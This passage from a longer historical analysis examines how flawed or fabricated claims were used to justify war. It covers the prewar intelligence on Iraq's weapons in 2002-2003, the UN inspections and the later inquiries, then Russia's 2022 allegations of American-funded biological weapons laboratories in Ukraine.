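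Iraq had declared that rocket to inspectors in 1996. Its casing was made of the same alloy as the tubes and had exactly the same dimensions, and the Department of Energy had circulated the measurements in August 2001. But the army's conventional weapons experts advised that the tubes would make poor rockets, and the two analysts mainly responsible later said they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

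The tubes would have worked in centrifuges, but badly. Iraq's pre-1991 prototype could do four to five times as much enrichment as a machine built with them. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these machines to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more centrifuges than any country building a secret bomb had ever run. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission pointed out that by then no evidence could have disproved the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges.

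The public heard little of this argument. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The classified estimate recorded the dissent of the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau. In October the CIA published a version stating that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought otherwise, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts.

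After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country for weapons. It found that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets and had stopped its centrifuge work in 1991. The strict specifications that had looked suspicious came partly from engineers who were afraid of their boss and were trying to make the rockets more accurate.

### Uranium from Niger

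In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service, later identified as Italy's, sent the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium. One claimed to give the text of a contract for 500 tonnes. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. He also said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the matter drop. People who believed the uranium claim and people who doubted it could both find support in Wilson's report.

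An Italian journalist gave the papers behind the uranium story to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be forgeries. The CIA's weapons analysts waited months to ask for copies and kept citing the uranium deal to senior officials without mentioning the warning. In early October the CIA's director, George Tenet, had persuaded the White House to cut a similar claim from a speech. But Bush made the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, saying that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa.

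The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, received the documents from the United States that winter and recognised them as forgeries almost at once. The letterhead, the signatures and some official titles were wrong. One letter referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Inspectors also compared the papers with real correspondence from Niger's government. The CIA recalled its reports in April, after the invasion, and in July the White House conceded that the sentence should not have been in the speech.

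Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service who reviewed Britain's intelligence in 2004, concluded that the British claim did not depend on those papers. He called it well-founded because other intelligence indicated that an Iraqi official had visited Niger in 1999 to ask about uranium. Iraqis said the official had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad, and the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Butler may be right that an Iraqi raised the subject, but this would have been weak evidence of a bomb programme, because Iraq had no working enrichment plant and already had several hundred tonnes of raw uranium in storage under the IAEA's seals.

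### The mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks came almost entirely from one man, codenamed Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him but would not let Americans do so. It passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon's intelligence collectors issued nearly 100 reports based on his account between January 2000 and September 2001. They considered themselves a "conduit" and never tried to establish whether he was honest.

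Warnings about Curveball accumulated for almost three years. In May 2000 an American official who was allowed to meet him noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 the Germans called him "out of control". Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks took, but analysts guessed that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another allied intelligence service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true.

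Nevertheless, the agencies went from writing that Iraq could have biological weapons to writing in the October estimate, with "high confidence", that it had them. They attributed the information about the trucks to "multiple sensitive sources", but everyone except the main source had provided only one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of these other informants a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report. As with the five reasons for believing in the second Tonkin attack, the evidence seemed stronger than it was because most of it came from the same place.

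The CIA division that dealt with the Germans tried to stop the claim. In the autumn of 2002, a German official told the division's chief over lunch that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be "a fabricator". On 19 December, one of the chief's senior officers argued at a meeting at CIA headquarters that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst argued the opposite just as strongly, and the official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst. On 27 January 2003, the CIA's station in Germany warned that the Germans had been unable to verify the reports.

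The division chief told the commissioners that he then warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, who answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin did not remember the conversation and said he would never have let the material into a speech had he heard such doubts. Two colleagues remembered the division chief describing the exchange to them, which makes his version more likely but does not prove it. Nobody passed these doubts on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove weak material from his speech to the Security Council. On 5 February he told the Council that the United States had "firsthand descriptions" of biological weapons factories on wheels.

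In the spring of 2003 American troops found two trailers that the CIA announced were probably mobile biological weapons factories. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. In May 2004 the CIA withdrew the reports of Curveball, the informant who had described the mobile factories. Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, told the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had invented the story because he wanted to bring down Saddam's government.

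### Forty-five minutes

On 24 September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. In the foreword Blair wrote that Iraq's military planning allowed some of the weapons to be ready "within 45 minutes of an order to use them", and the document repeated the claim three times. The claim came from a single report that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had received a few weeks earlier. In it, an established informant passed on what he had heard from someone in the Iraqi military.

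British intelligence officials understood the report to concern battlefield munitions, such as shells that troops could move quickly from forward stores to the guns. The dossier did not mention this. The *Sun* told its readers that they were "45 mins from doom", as though the weapons could reach British bases in Cyprus. The defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, knew that the claim was about short-range weapons but did not correct the newspapers. Blair told Parliament in February 2004 that he had not known this when the House of Commons voted for war.

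Brian Jones, who ran the defence ministry's section for analysing intelligence on chemical and biological weapons, complained in writing five days before the dossier was published that its language was too strong. His superiors replied that a new MI6 report settled the matter but was too secret for his staff to see. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. It also withdrew the report that Iraq could ready such weapons within 45 minutes, as the government told Parliament in October 2004. By then the Iraq Survey Group had established that Iraq had no stocks of these weapons.

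### What the inspectors could do and what they found

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and gave the inspectors stronger powers than their predecessors. They could inspect any site immediately and without notice, including Saddam's palaces. They could also freeze activity at a site, fly their own aircraft and interview anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad. Iraq had thirty days to declare all its weapons programmes.

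Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and lawyer, led UNMOVIC, the UN commission that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian, led the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. Their teams arrived on 27 November 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites. The teams visited more than 100 sites that no inspector had seen before. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where its teams were going.

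The most important forbidden item the inspectors found was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that flew farther than the Council allowed. Iraq disputed the range but agreed to destroy the missiles, and Blix's staff supervised the destruction of 72. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix (2003) told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. Inspectors also found more than 200 undeclared missile engines, a few empty chemical warheads and a small amount of a chemical used to make mustard gas. At a pit where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs in 1991, diggers had accounted for 128 by March, which supported Iraq's account but did not quite prove it. The inspectors found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no mobile weapons factories.

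Blix criticised Iraq as well as the claims against it. In January he told the Council that Iraq had given prompt access almost everywhere, as UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reports, but had not really accepted the demand to disarm. By 7 March he saw an "acceleration" of Iraqi efforts, though he would not call them the immediate cooperation that Resolution 1441 required. Inspectors asked for 54 private interviews and got 14, and could not be sure that nobody was listening. Blix later wrote in his memoirs that he too had suspected Iraq of hiding weapons.

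ElBaradei could be more definite when he reported to the Council on 7 March. He said that the Niger papers were "not authentic" and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. His experts had read the rocket project's designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and learned that the tubes' original specifications came from measuring a few imported rockets before 1987. He told the Council, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that after three months the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme.

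Nuclear inspectors had an easier job than those looking for biological weapons, because enriching uranium takes large plants, special equipment and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors have some hope of finding. A modest brewery or vaccine plant could make anthrax, and a few thousand litres are easy to hide. For that reason Blix would say only that he had found nothing. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) records his warning in June 2003 that gaps in Iraq's accounts did not prove that the missing weapons still existed.

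The inspectors came close to the truth because they could test particular claims against things American and British analysts had never seen, such as the actual rocket workshop and genuine letters from Niger. They also had no estimate of their own to defend. The claims helped by giving them places to check. Blix told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors, and he later told the BBC that tips from intelligence agencies had led to finds in only three places, none involving weapons of mass destruction.

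Blix said on 7 March 2003 that even with full Iraqi cooperation, the remaining tasks would not take "years, nor weeks, but months". Monitoring would then have continued indefinitely, to raise the alarm if Iraq resumed work on banned weapons.

### Why the war did not wait

The American and British governments did not treat the inspectors' failure to find weapons as evidence that Iraq had none. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, and officials who already believed it had weapons could take every empty warehouse as a sign that Iraq had hidden them. American officials also remembered 1991, when inspectors had uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that intelligence agencies had missed. In February 2003, during the third month of inspections, the CIA issued a paper listing 21 biological agents that Iraq could use.

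The military timetable worked against the inspectors too. Blix acknowledged that Iraq was probably cooperating because of "strong outside pressure", meaning the American and British troops gathering in the Gulf. More than 200,000 troops could not stay there indefinitely, and commanders wanted to avoid fighting in protective suits in the summer heat. Supporters of the war had a serious argument, since Saddam might well have gone back to obstructing the inspectors if the army had left. But governments could have kept a smaller force in place, or set a later deadline as several members of the Security Council proposed.

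Britain badly wanted the Council's explicit approval. Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a second resolution on 24 February and later added a deadline of 17 March for Iraq to comply. The resolution needed nine votes and no veto to pass. Only the three sponsors and Bulgaria clearly supported it. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria wanted the inspections to continue, and six smaller states (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) would not commit themselves. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said France would vote no "whatever the circumstances". The sponsors withdrew the text on 17 March without a vote and blamed France, although they had not secured nine votes either.

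By then the United States had advised ElBaradei to take his inspectors out of Baghdad, and the Secretary-General withdrew all UN staff on 18 March. Blix had just finished the work programme that the Council had ordered in 1999. It listed the remaining disarmament tasks and reported that inspectors had detected no forbidden activity dating from 1998 to 2002. He presented it on 19 March, and the bombing began that night.

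Without a new resolution, the two governments relied on old ones. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to expel Iraq from Kuwait and restore peace in the region (Resolution 678). In 1991 it had made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire (Resolution 687). Lawyers for both governments argued that Iraq had broken this condition, as Resolution 1441 had confirmed, and that the breach revived the authority to use force. Most international lawyers rejected this because they held that the Council, not individual members, had to decide what should follow a breach. The American and British ambassadors had also assured the Council in November that Resolution 1441 contained no "hidden triggers". The American government also claimed a right to defend itself. This went well beyond Webster's formula in the *Caroline* case, because nobody claimed that an Iraqi attack was about to happen. By any ordinary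 reading, the invasion was preventive force.

Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, rejected the self-defence argument and had doubts about relying on the old resolutions. On 7 March he advised Blair privately that there was a "reasonable case" for relying on them but that the safest course was a new resolution. He added that Britain would need "hard evidence" of Iraqi non-compliance and that the inspectors' views would be "highly significant". Military chiefs asked for a plainer answer. By 13 March Goldsmith had decided that the war would be lawful if Iraq was still in breach, and Blair's office replied that it was "unequivocally" the prime minister's view that Iraq was. The legal case therefore rested on a finding of fact that Blair made himself, eight days after the inspectors had told the Council they needed months to settle the question.

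On 17 March, Goldsmith published a one-page answer that mentioned none of his earlier doubts. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned and called the invasion a crime of aggression.

### The votes

Congress authorised force against Iraq before any inspector had arrived. The House of Representatives voted for it on 10 October 2002 by 296 to 133, and the Senate early the next morning by 77 to 23. Members could read the full classified estimate, with its dissents, in guarded rooms, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. That summary was more confident than the full text. Officials had been preparing a public paper on Iraq's weapons since May, and when they tried to match it with the summary, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the main judgements.

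The House of Commons voted on 18 March 2003, the day after the last inspection. An amendment stating that the case for war had not yet been proved failed by 396 votes to 217, with 139 members of Blair's own Labour Party supporting it. The main motion then passed by 412 to 149. Members had Blix's reports, so they could not plead ignorance as easily as Congress could. But they did not have Goldsmith's full advice, and most had no reason to doubt that the secret intelligence was stronger than the published part.

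The American authorisation for the war stayed in force for more than twenty years after Saddam Hussein's government fell. Barack Obama's administration cited it in 2014 as an additional basis for bombing the Islamic State group, and Donald Trump's cited it in January 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. The Senate voted to repeal it in 2023, but the House did not act. Congress repealed it in the annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025.

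### What the inquiries concluded

Bush's WMD Commission published its conclusions in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). The main congressional account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Britain held two inquiries. Butler's took five months, and the inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, took seven years.

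| Inquiry | Date | Main conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee | July 2004 | The intelligence reports did not support most of the estimate's main judgements, or the agencies overstated them |
| Butler review | July 2004 | Officials put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear and should have explained the 45-minute claim or left it out. Butler found no deliberate distortion |
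| Iraq Survey Group | September 2004 | Iraq had no significant stocks and no active programmes. Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have some |
| WMD Commission | March 2005 | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements, but they told Bush what they believed |
| Chilcot inquiry | July 2016 | Britain went to war before exhausting the peaceful options. Saddam posed no imminent threat, and ministers presented the danger with a certainty that the evidence did not justify |

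These verdicts differ partly because the inquiries had different jobs. The American commissioners, quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, wrote that they were "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used" the intelligence. The Senate committee put off that question until after the 2004 election. It published two of the five remaining parts of its inquiry in September 2006, and Rockefeller (2006) presented them in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*. The part on public statements did not appear until June 2008. In that part, a majority that included two Republicans found that most of the officials' statements about weapons matched the intelligence but left out the disagreements. They also found that the intelligence had contradicted statements that Saddam was ready to give weapons to terrorists.

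Chilcot had the widest remit and was the hardest on the politicians. He concluded that most of the Council had wanted inspections to continue and that Britain had undermined the Council's authority while claiming to uphold it. On the legal question, he said only that the way the government had reached its decision was "far from satisfactory". He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly inserted intelligence into the dossier.

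### Error, pressure or deceit

The commissioners interviewed the analysts who had written the estimate, and all of them denied changing a judgement under political pressure. An internal CIA inquiry was told the same, and also that the Iraq analysts had been under more pressure than any others in the agency's history to produce a large amount of work for very senior people. The WMD Commission considered this pressure legitimate because policymakers are entitled to ask hard questions.

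Critics thought the commissioners had defined political pressure too narrowly to find it. Slate's *The Big Idea* objected that they looked only for analysts who had altered a judgement on demand, and pointed to evidence in their own report. The Department of Energy had rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme but still agreed that Iraq was restarting one. One of its analysts explained that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) found another example near the end of the report's Iraq chapter, which says that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball.

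Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, has been cited on both sides of this dispute. The commissioners report that the holder of his post told them of a "zeitgeist" in which policymakers were focused on Iraq's weapons and analysts increasingly thought war inevitable, but that he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion. Truthdig's *CIA Veteran* summarises a later interview in which Pillar argued that the inquiries had missed subtler forms of politicisation. The two statements are compatible, because an analyst who expects a war anyway and knows which findings his superiors will welcome may stop looking for reasons to doubt without being ordered to.

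Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied intelligence failures for the CIA, thought the inquiries expected too much from better methods. In a 2006 article and a 2010 book, he argued that the agencies' belief was plausible given Saddam's history, and that careful analysts would still have judged that Iraq probably had weapons, though with much less certainty. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made broadly the same mistake, which is hard to explain by pressure from Washington. They may not have reached their conclusions independently, however, because the allies had been sharing reports without always sharing the sources.

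Jervis explains why officials believed in the weapons better than he explains why the public heard so little doubt. Chaim Kaufmann addressed the second question in a 2004 article in *International Security*. He called it threat inflation when officials make claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, choose the worst case on one unrelated question after another, apply lower standards to alarming evidence than to reassuring evidence, or argue in a circle. The administration argued in a circle when it treated Saddam's hostility as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of hostility. Kaufmann thought democratic debate failed to expose such claims because the White House controlled which secrets came out, presidents have unusual authority on foreign policy, the press and the opposition did little to challenge the administration, and the attacks of 11 September 2001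 had frightened people.

John Mearsheimer went further in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011). He distinguishes lying from concealment and from spin, which means arranging facts to one's advantage. He concludes that Bush's officials lied outright on several points, including when they claimed to be certain about the weapons, claimed to have firm evidence of an alliance between Saddam and Osama bin Laden, and said they had not yet decided on war. He thinks leaders, especially democratic leaders who want to fight a war they do not strictly need, lie to their own people more often than to other governments.

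His charge is strongest on al-Qaeda and on timing. Minutes of a meeting in Downing Street on 23 July 2002 record the head of MI6 reporting from Washington that officials there regarded war as inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". On the weapons, there is considerable evidence that leaders believed their own claim. American troops entered Iraq in protective suits, and the administration sent more than a thousand people to find the stocks, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had known there were none. But leaders who believed the weapons existed could still lie about how sure they were. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt", although the agencies' own files contained many doubts.

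Four kinds of fault therefore combined in the Iraq case. Curveball and whoever forged the Niger papers fabricated claims. Most analysts honestly but wrongly concluded that Iraq had the weapons. Politicians then exaggerated the threat, and some of them also used the weapons partly as a pretext. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was "the one reason everyone could agree on". Others wanted to remove a dictator, reshape the Middle East or show American strength after 2001. People with such motives could still sincerely believe that Iraq had the weapons, so a test of their sincerity on that claim would not have exposed the error.

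### The price of not waiting

The evidence was divided differently in 2003 than in 1964. American and British agencies made the accusations, while Iraq had the sites, people and papers that could refute them. Iraq had a poor record of telling the truth, so its denials counted for little until someone else could confirm them.

The inspectors were in a position to check the claims about Iraq's weapons. They answered to the Security Council, had the necessary skills, and had access under Resolution 1441. How long a check took depended on the claim. Anyone who knew what a letter from Niger's government looked like could reject the forged uranium documents within hours, but the IAEA didn't receive them until about four months after the US embassy in Rome did. The agency took about three months to assess the aluminium tubes. Checking for chemical and biological weapons would have taken the further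 months that Blix had asked for, and even then some doubt would have remained.

The invasion began before the inspectors had finished. Waiting would have cost money, strained the army in the desert and perhaps given Saddam a chance to divide the Security Council. But it would have carried little military risk, because inspectors could arrive anywhere unannounced, which made it harder for Iraq to build or move weapons. Chilcot concluded that containment of Iraq could have continued for some time.

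The leaders responsible stayed in office for years. Bush won re-election in November 2004 and Blair in May 2005, though with a much smaller majority. Tenet resigned in 2004, and Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Powell called his speech to the Council a "blot" on his record. Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, was the only official convicted in connection with the claims. He had lied to investigators about the leak of the identity of Joseph Wilson's wife, a CIA officer. Bush commuted his prison sentence and Trump later pardoned him.

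The greater harm to the two countries was their loss of credibility, which mattered when a later claim was true. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used. David Cameron, by then prime minister, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle against the Syrian government. He admitted that Iraq had "poisoned the well" of public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272.

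## 2022: Russia's claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 March it announced that its troops had found evidence of an American military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories existed, and the Pentagon had paid for work at many of them, but there is no public evidence that anyone there was making weapons. Unlike the Bush administration, which spent months accusing Iraq before attacking it, Russia pressed its accusation mostly after the invasion, to defend a war it had already started. By most estimates the war has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

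### What the laboratories were

The Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Its collapse in 1991 left collections of dangerous microbes in poorly guarded institutes, some of them in newly independent Ukraine. That year the US Congress began paying to secure Soviet weapons and materials, through what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The Pentagon extended this work to Ukrainian public-health and veterinary laboratories under an August 2005 agreement with Ukraine's health ministry.

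The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) runs the programme for the Pentagon. According to its fact sheet, 46 laboratories and other facilities received support. The money paid for better security where staff kept pathogens and for help detecting and reporting outbreaks. *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), released by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the cost of four of the laboratories, including a diagnostic laboratory in Kherson and one at the anti-plague institute in Odesa, as between $1.7 million and $3.5 million each.

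The programme was not secret. Two weeks into the war, the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022) noted that the American embassy's website, annual budget requests and congressional hearings had all described it.

The laboratories did hold dangerous microbes, as any laboratory must to recognise anthrax or cholera in a patient's sample. The Convention allows this because it bans agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vial of anthrax in a freezer therefore does not by itself prove a violation. An inspector would also need to know how much there was and what the staff were doing with it.

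### An old accusation

In the 1980s the KGB spread a story that American military scientists had created the AIDS virus. Russian officials later made accusations about laboratories that the United States supported in former Soviet republics. In 2018 General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, claimed that dozens of people had died in secret tests at an American-funded centre in Georgia. Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the centre that November. Russia declined to send anyone and kept making the accusation.

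In April 2021 Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that American-controlled biological laboratories were multiplying, mainly near the borders of Russia and China. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, wrote in The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* that Russia's campaign of such claims became more forceful in the months before the invasion. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on online threats, described the campaign in *Russian State-Sponsored Amplification of Bio Lab Disinformation Amid War in Ukraine* (2022) as a cohesive state-sponsored effort aimed at the Ukrainian laboratories. On 4 February 2022 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping said in a joint statement that American and allied "bioweapons activities" threatened the security of both countries.

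Russian officials had little excuse for misunderstanding the programme. The American ambassador to the UN pointed out that Russia had taken part in the same kind of cooperation, including on biological threats, for nearly two decades (Quinn, 2022, *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States*).

### From side issue to defence of the war

Putin gave his reasons for the invasion in a televised speech on the morning it began. He cited the expansion of NATO and Article 51 of the UN Charter, and said he was protecting people in eastern Ukraine from genocide, a claim that Ukraine soon challenged in court. He said Ukraine's leaders wanted nuclear weapons, but he did not mention biological laboratories. He also said Powell's 2003 presentation to the Security Council on Iraq had been a fake, and gave it as an example of why nobody should trust the United States.

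The same day, an anonymous American Twitter account brought the biological claim to a large audience by suggesting that Russian missiles were aimed at American laboratories. The Russian government took up the claim within two weeks. *Ukraine* (2022), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, dates the government's first announcement to 6 March. Four days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the experiments in the laboratories "were absolutely not peaceful". Putin repeated the accusation in a speech on 16 March.

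Two real events helped the story spread. When the invasion began, Ukraine's health ministry told laboratories to destroy dangerous pathogens, and Russia published the orders as proof of a cover-up. The World Health Organization confirmed that it had advised Ukraine to do this because shelling could release the microbes. On 8 March Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, told a Senate committee that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" and that she feared Russian forces might seize them. People who already believed in secret weapons laboratories took this as a confession. On 11 March the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, was more careful. She told the Security Council that Ukraine had no biological weapons programme and that the United States supported no biological weapons laboratories there, a statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Ukraine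 Factsheet*.

Pandora Report (2026), the newsletter of George Mason University's biodefence programme, calls the allegations "one of the key justifications" for the invasion. They became one, but the dates do not suggest that they played a key role at the start. Russia's upper house had authorised force abroad on 22 February on other grounds, whereas Congress in 1964 and the House of Commons in 2003 voted largely on the strength of the Tonkin and Iraq claims. Checking those claims in time could have stopped a war, or at least a vote for one, but inspecting Ukrainian laboratories could not have stopped the invasion.

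A claim made after the fighting starts can still persuade citizens that the war is necessary and give friendly governments something to cite when they refuse to condemn it. It can also prepare the way for an attack blamed on the other side. In late March 2022, NATO and the G7 governments warned that Russia might be planning to use chemical or biological weapons and blame Ukraine. No biological attack followed, although the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

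### The consultative meeting in Geneva

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can ask the accused state for answers under Article V and complain to the Security Council under Article VI.

Russia first raised the matter at two Council meetings in March and another in May, then turned to Article V. On 13 June it sent the United States a diplomatic note with what it called questions. The Americans replied ten days later that the note contained only assertions and misreadings of public documents. On 29 June Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting of all the treaty's members. The only previous one, in 1997, did not resolve Cuba's accusation that the United States had scattered crop-eating insects over the island.

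The meeting opened on 26 August for a short procedural session and ran from 5 to 9 September. It was closed to the public, but governments published more than 70 papers from it. Russia made four main points:

- The United States had issued a patent that Russia thought could have uses in biological warfare. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, later described a patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes.
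- Ukrainian laboratories kept microbes that had, in Russia's view, little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine.
- A Turkish-made drone could carry equipment for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol.
- American funding of the laboratories itself violated the Convention.

These are weak grounds for alleging a weapons programme. A device can be patented without ever being built. Nebenzia also argued that Ukraine's stocks of cholera and anthrax were unlikely to be for peaceful use, since the country had no mass outbreaks. But laboratories keep samples to help doctors catch cases early, and Ukraine had seen cholera in Mariupol in 2011 and anthrax near Odesa in 2018. The British ambassador said some of Russia's evidence consisted of images copied from Wikipedia.

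Of the treaty's 185 members, 89 attended, as did Syria, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. In *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Lentzos sorted the attending countries by what they said in their published statements.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Said that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty | Russia alone |
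| Supported the consultation and thought Russia's questions deserved answers | 8 (Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe) |
| Rejected the allegations | 42, besides the United States and Ukraine |
| Supported the treaty's procedures without taking a side | 12 |
| Published no view | 25 |

Most news reports gave a count of 35 to 7, which made Russia look less isolated than it was. None of its seven supporters publicly said that anyone had violated the treaty. Lentzos also noted that many Middle Eastern governments kept silent.

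The meeting ended with a report that the members had reached no consensus. This was almost inevitable, because a finding needed the agreement of everyone present, including the accuser and the accused. Zanders suggests in The Trench that a large qualified majority should be enough for a finding. He concedes that such a vote would express the opinion of governments rather than establish a fact.

### The complaint to the Security Council

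On 24 October 2022 Russia became the first state to complain under Article VI. Under that article, a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The document Russia circulated was 310 pages long according to Lederer (2022) of the Associated Press, and 309 according to Zanders. It contained questions, papers from Geneva and material that Russia had already shown at press conferences. Lentzos found that the members had seen the same evidence a few weeks earlier.

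Russia attached a draft resolution to set up an investigative commission of the Council's fifteen members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would report by 30 November, in time for a conference reviewing the treaty. The draft did not specify who would lead the commission, whom it could question or what would count as proof. During two rounds of talks, some members asked Russia to define the commission's mandate and structure, since later investigations would probably copy them. Russia put the text to a vote unchanged.

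At a meeting on 27 October, Nebenzia told the Council that the Pentagon had funded 30 laboratories in 14 Ukrainian towns by 2020. He said researchers there had studied whether migrating birds and bats could spread disease, and suggested the animals might be used to deliver pathogens. Thomas-Greenfield answered that public-health laboratories routinely study such animals because they carry diseases, and that "much like Russia, birds and bats don't tend to observe or respect sovereign borders". Albania's ambassador also questioned Russia's claims, asking how mosquitoes would tell Russians from Ukrainians.

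Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the same meeting that the United Nations knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, as his colleagues had said in March and May. He added that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. His first statement carried a good deal of weight with undecided members, but without an investigation it could not rule out a programme. Russia objected that the UN office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. That was true, but the office relies on unchecked declarations from every member of the treaty, including Russia.

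### Why ten members abstained

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted for the draft, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. Security Council Report explains that the three negative votes were not vetoes, because the draft needed nine votes in favour and would have failed without them. Zanders takes the result as a sign that the Council treated the question as procedural, so no veto applied. That inference seems unnecessary, because a draft with two votes in favour fails under either rule.

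Nine of the ten gave reasons, which the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) summarises. Ireland and Albania saw no credible evidence. Mexico said that Russia had not met the condition in Article VI and that no commission could do the work in 28 days. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation. The United Arab Emirates was wary of setting a precedent when members disagreed about how the article should work. India and Brazil asked for a binding verification system.

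Norway thought Russia's evidence worthless but abstained because it did not want to vote against an investigation as such. In *SC*, the text of her speech as Norway's deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022) says the abstention was meant "to safeguard the integrity of future good faith requests". Voting down Russia's complaint would have made it harder for a later government with real evidence of a weapons programme to use Article VI, while accepting it would have meant that any permanent member with a grievance could design its own investigation. She called it "deeply problematic" that Russia had written the resolution to deal with its own complaint.

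Lentzos concludes that thirteen of the fifteen members thought the allegations lacked evidence. This seems to overstate the agreement slightly, because Kenya, India and the Emirates spoke mainly about procedure, and Gabon, which had called for an independent inquiry a week earlier, did not explain its vote. But none of these governments supported the inquiry that Russia proposed.

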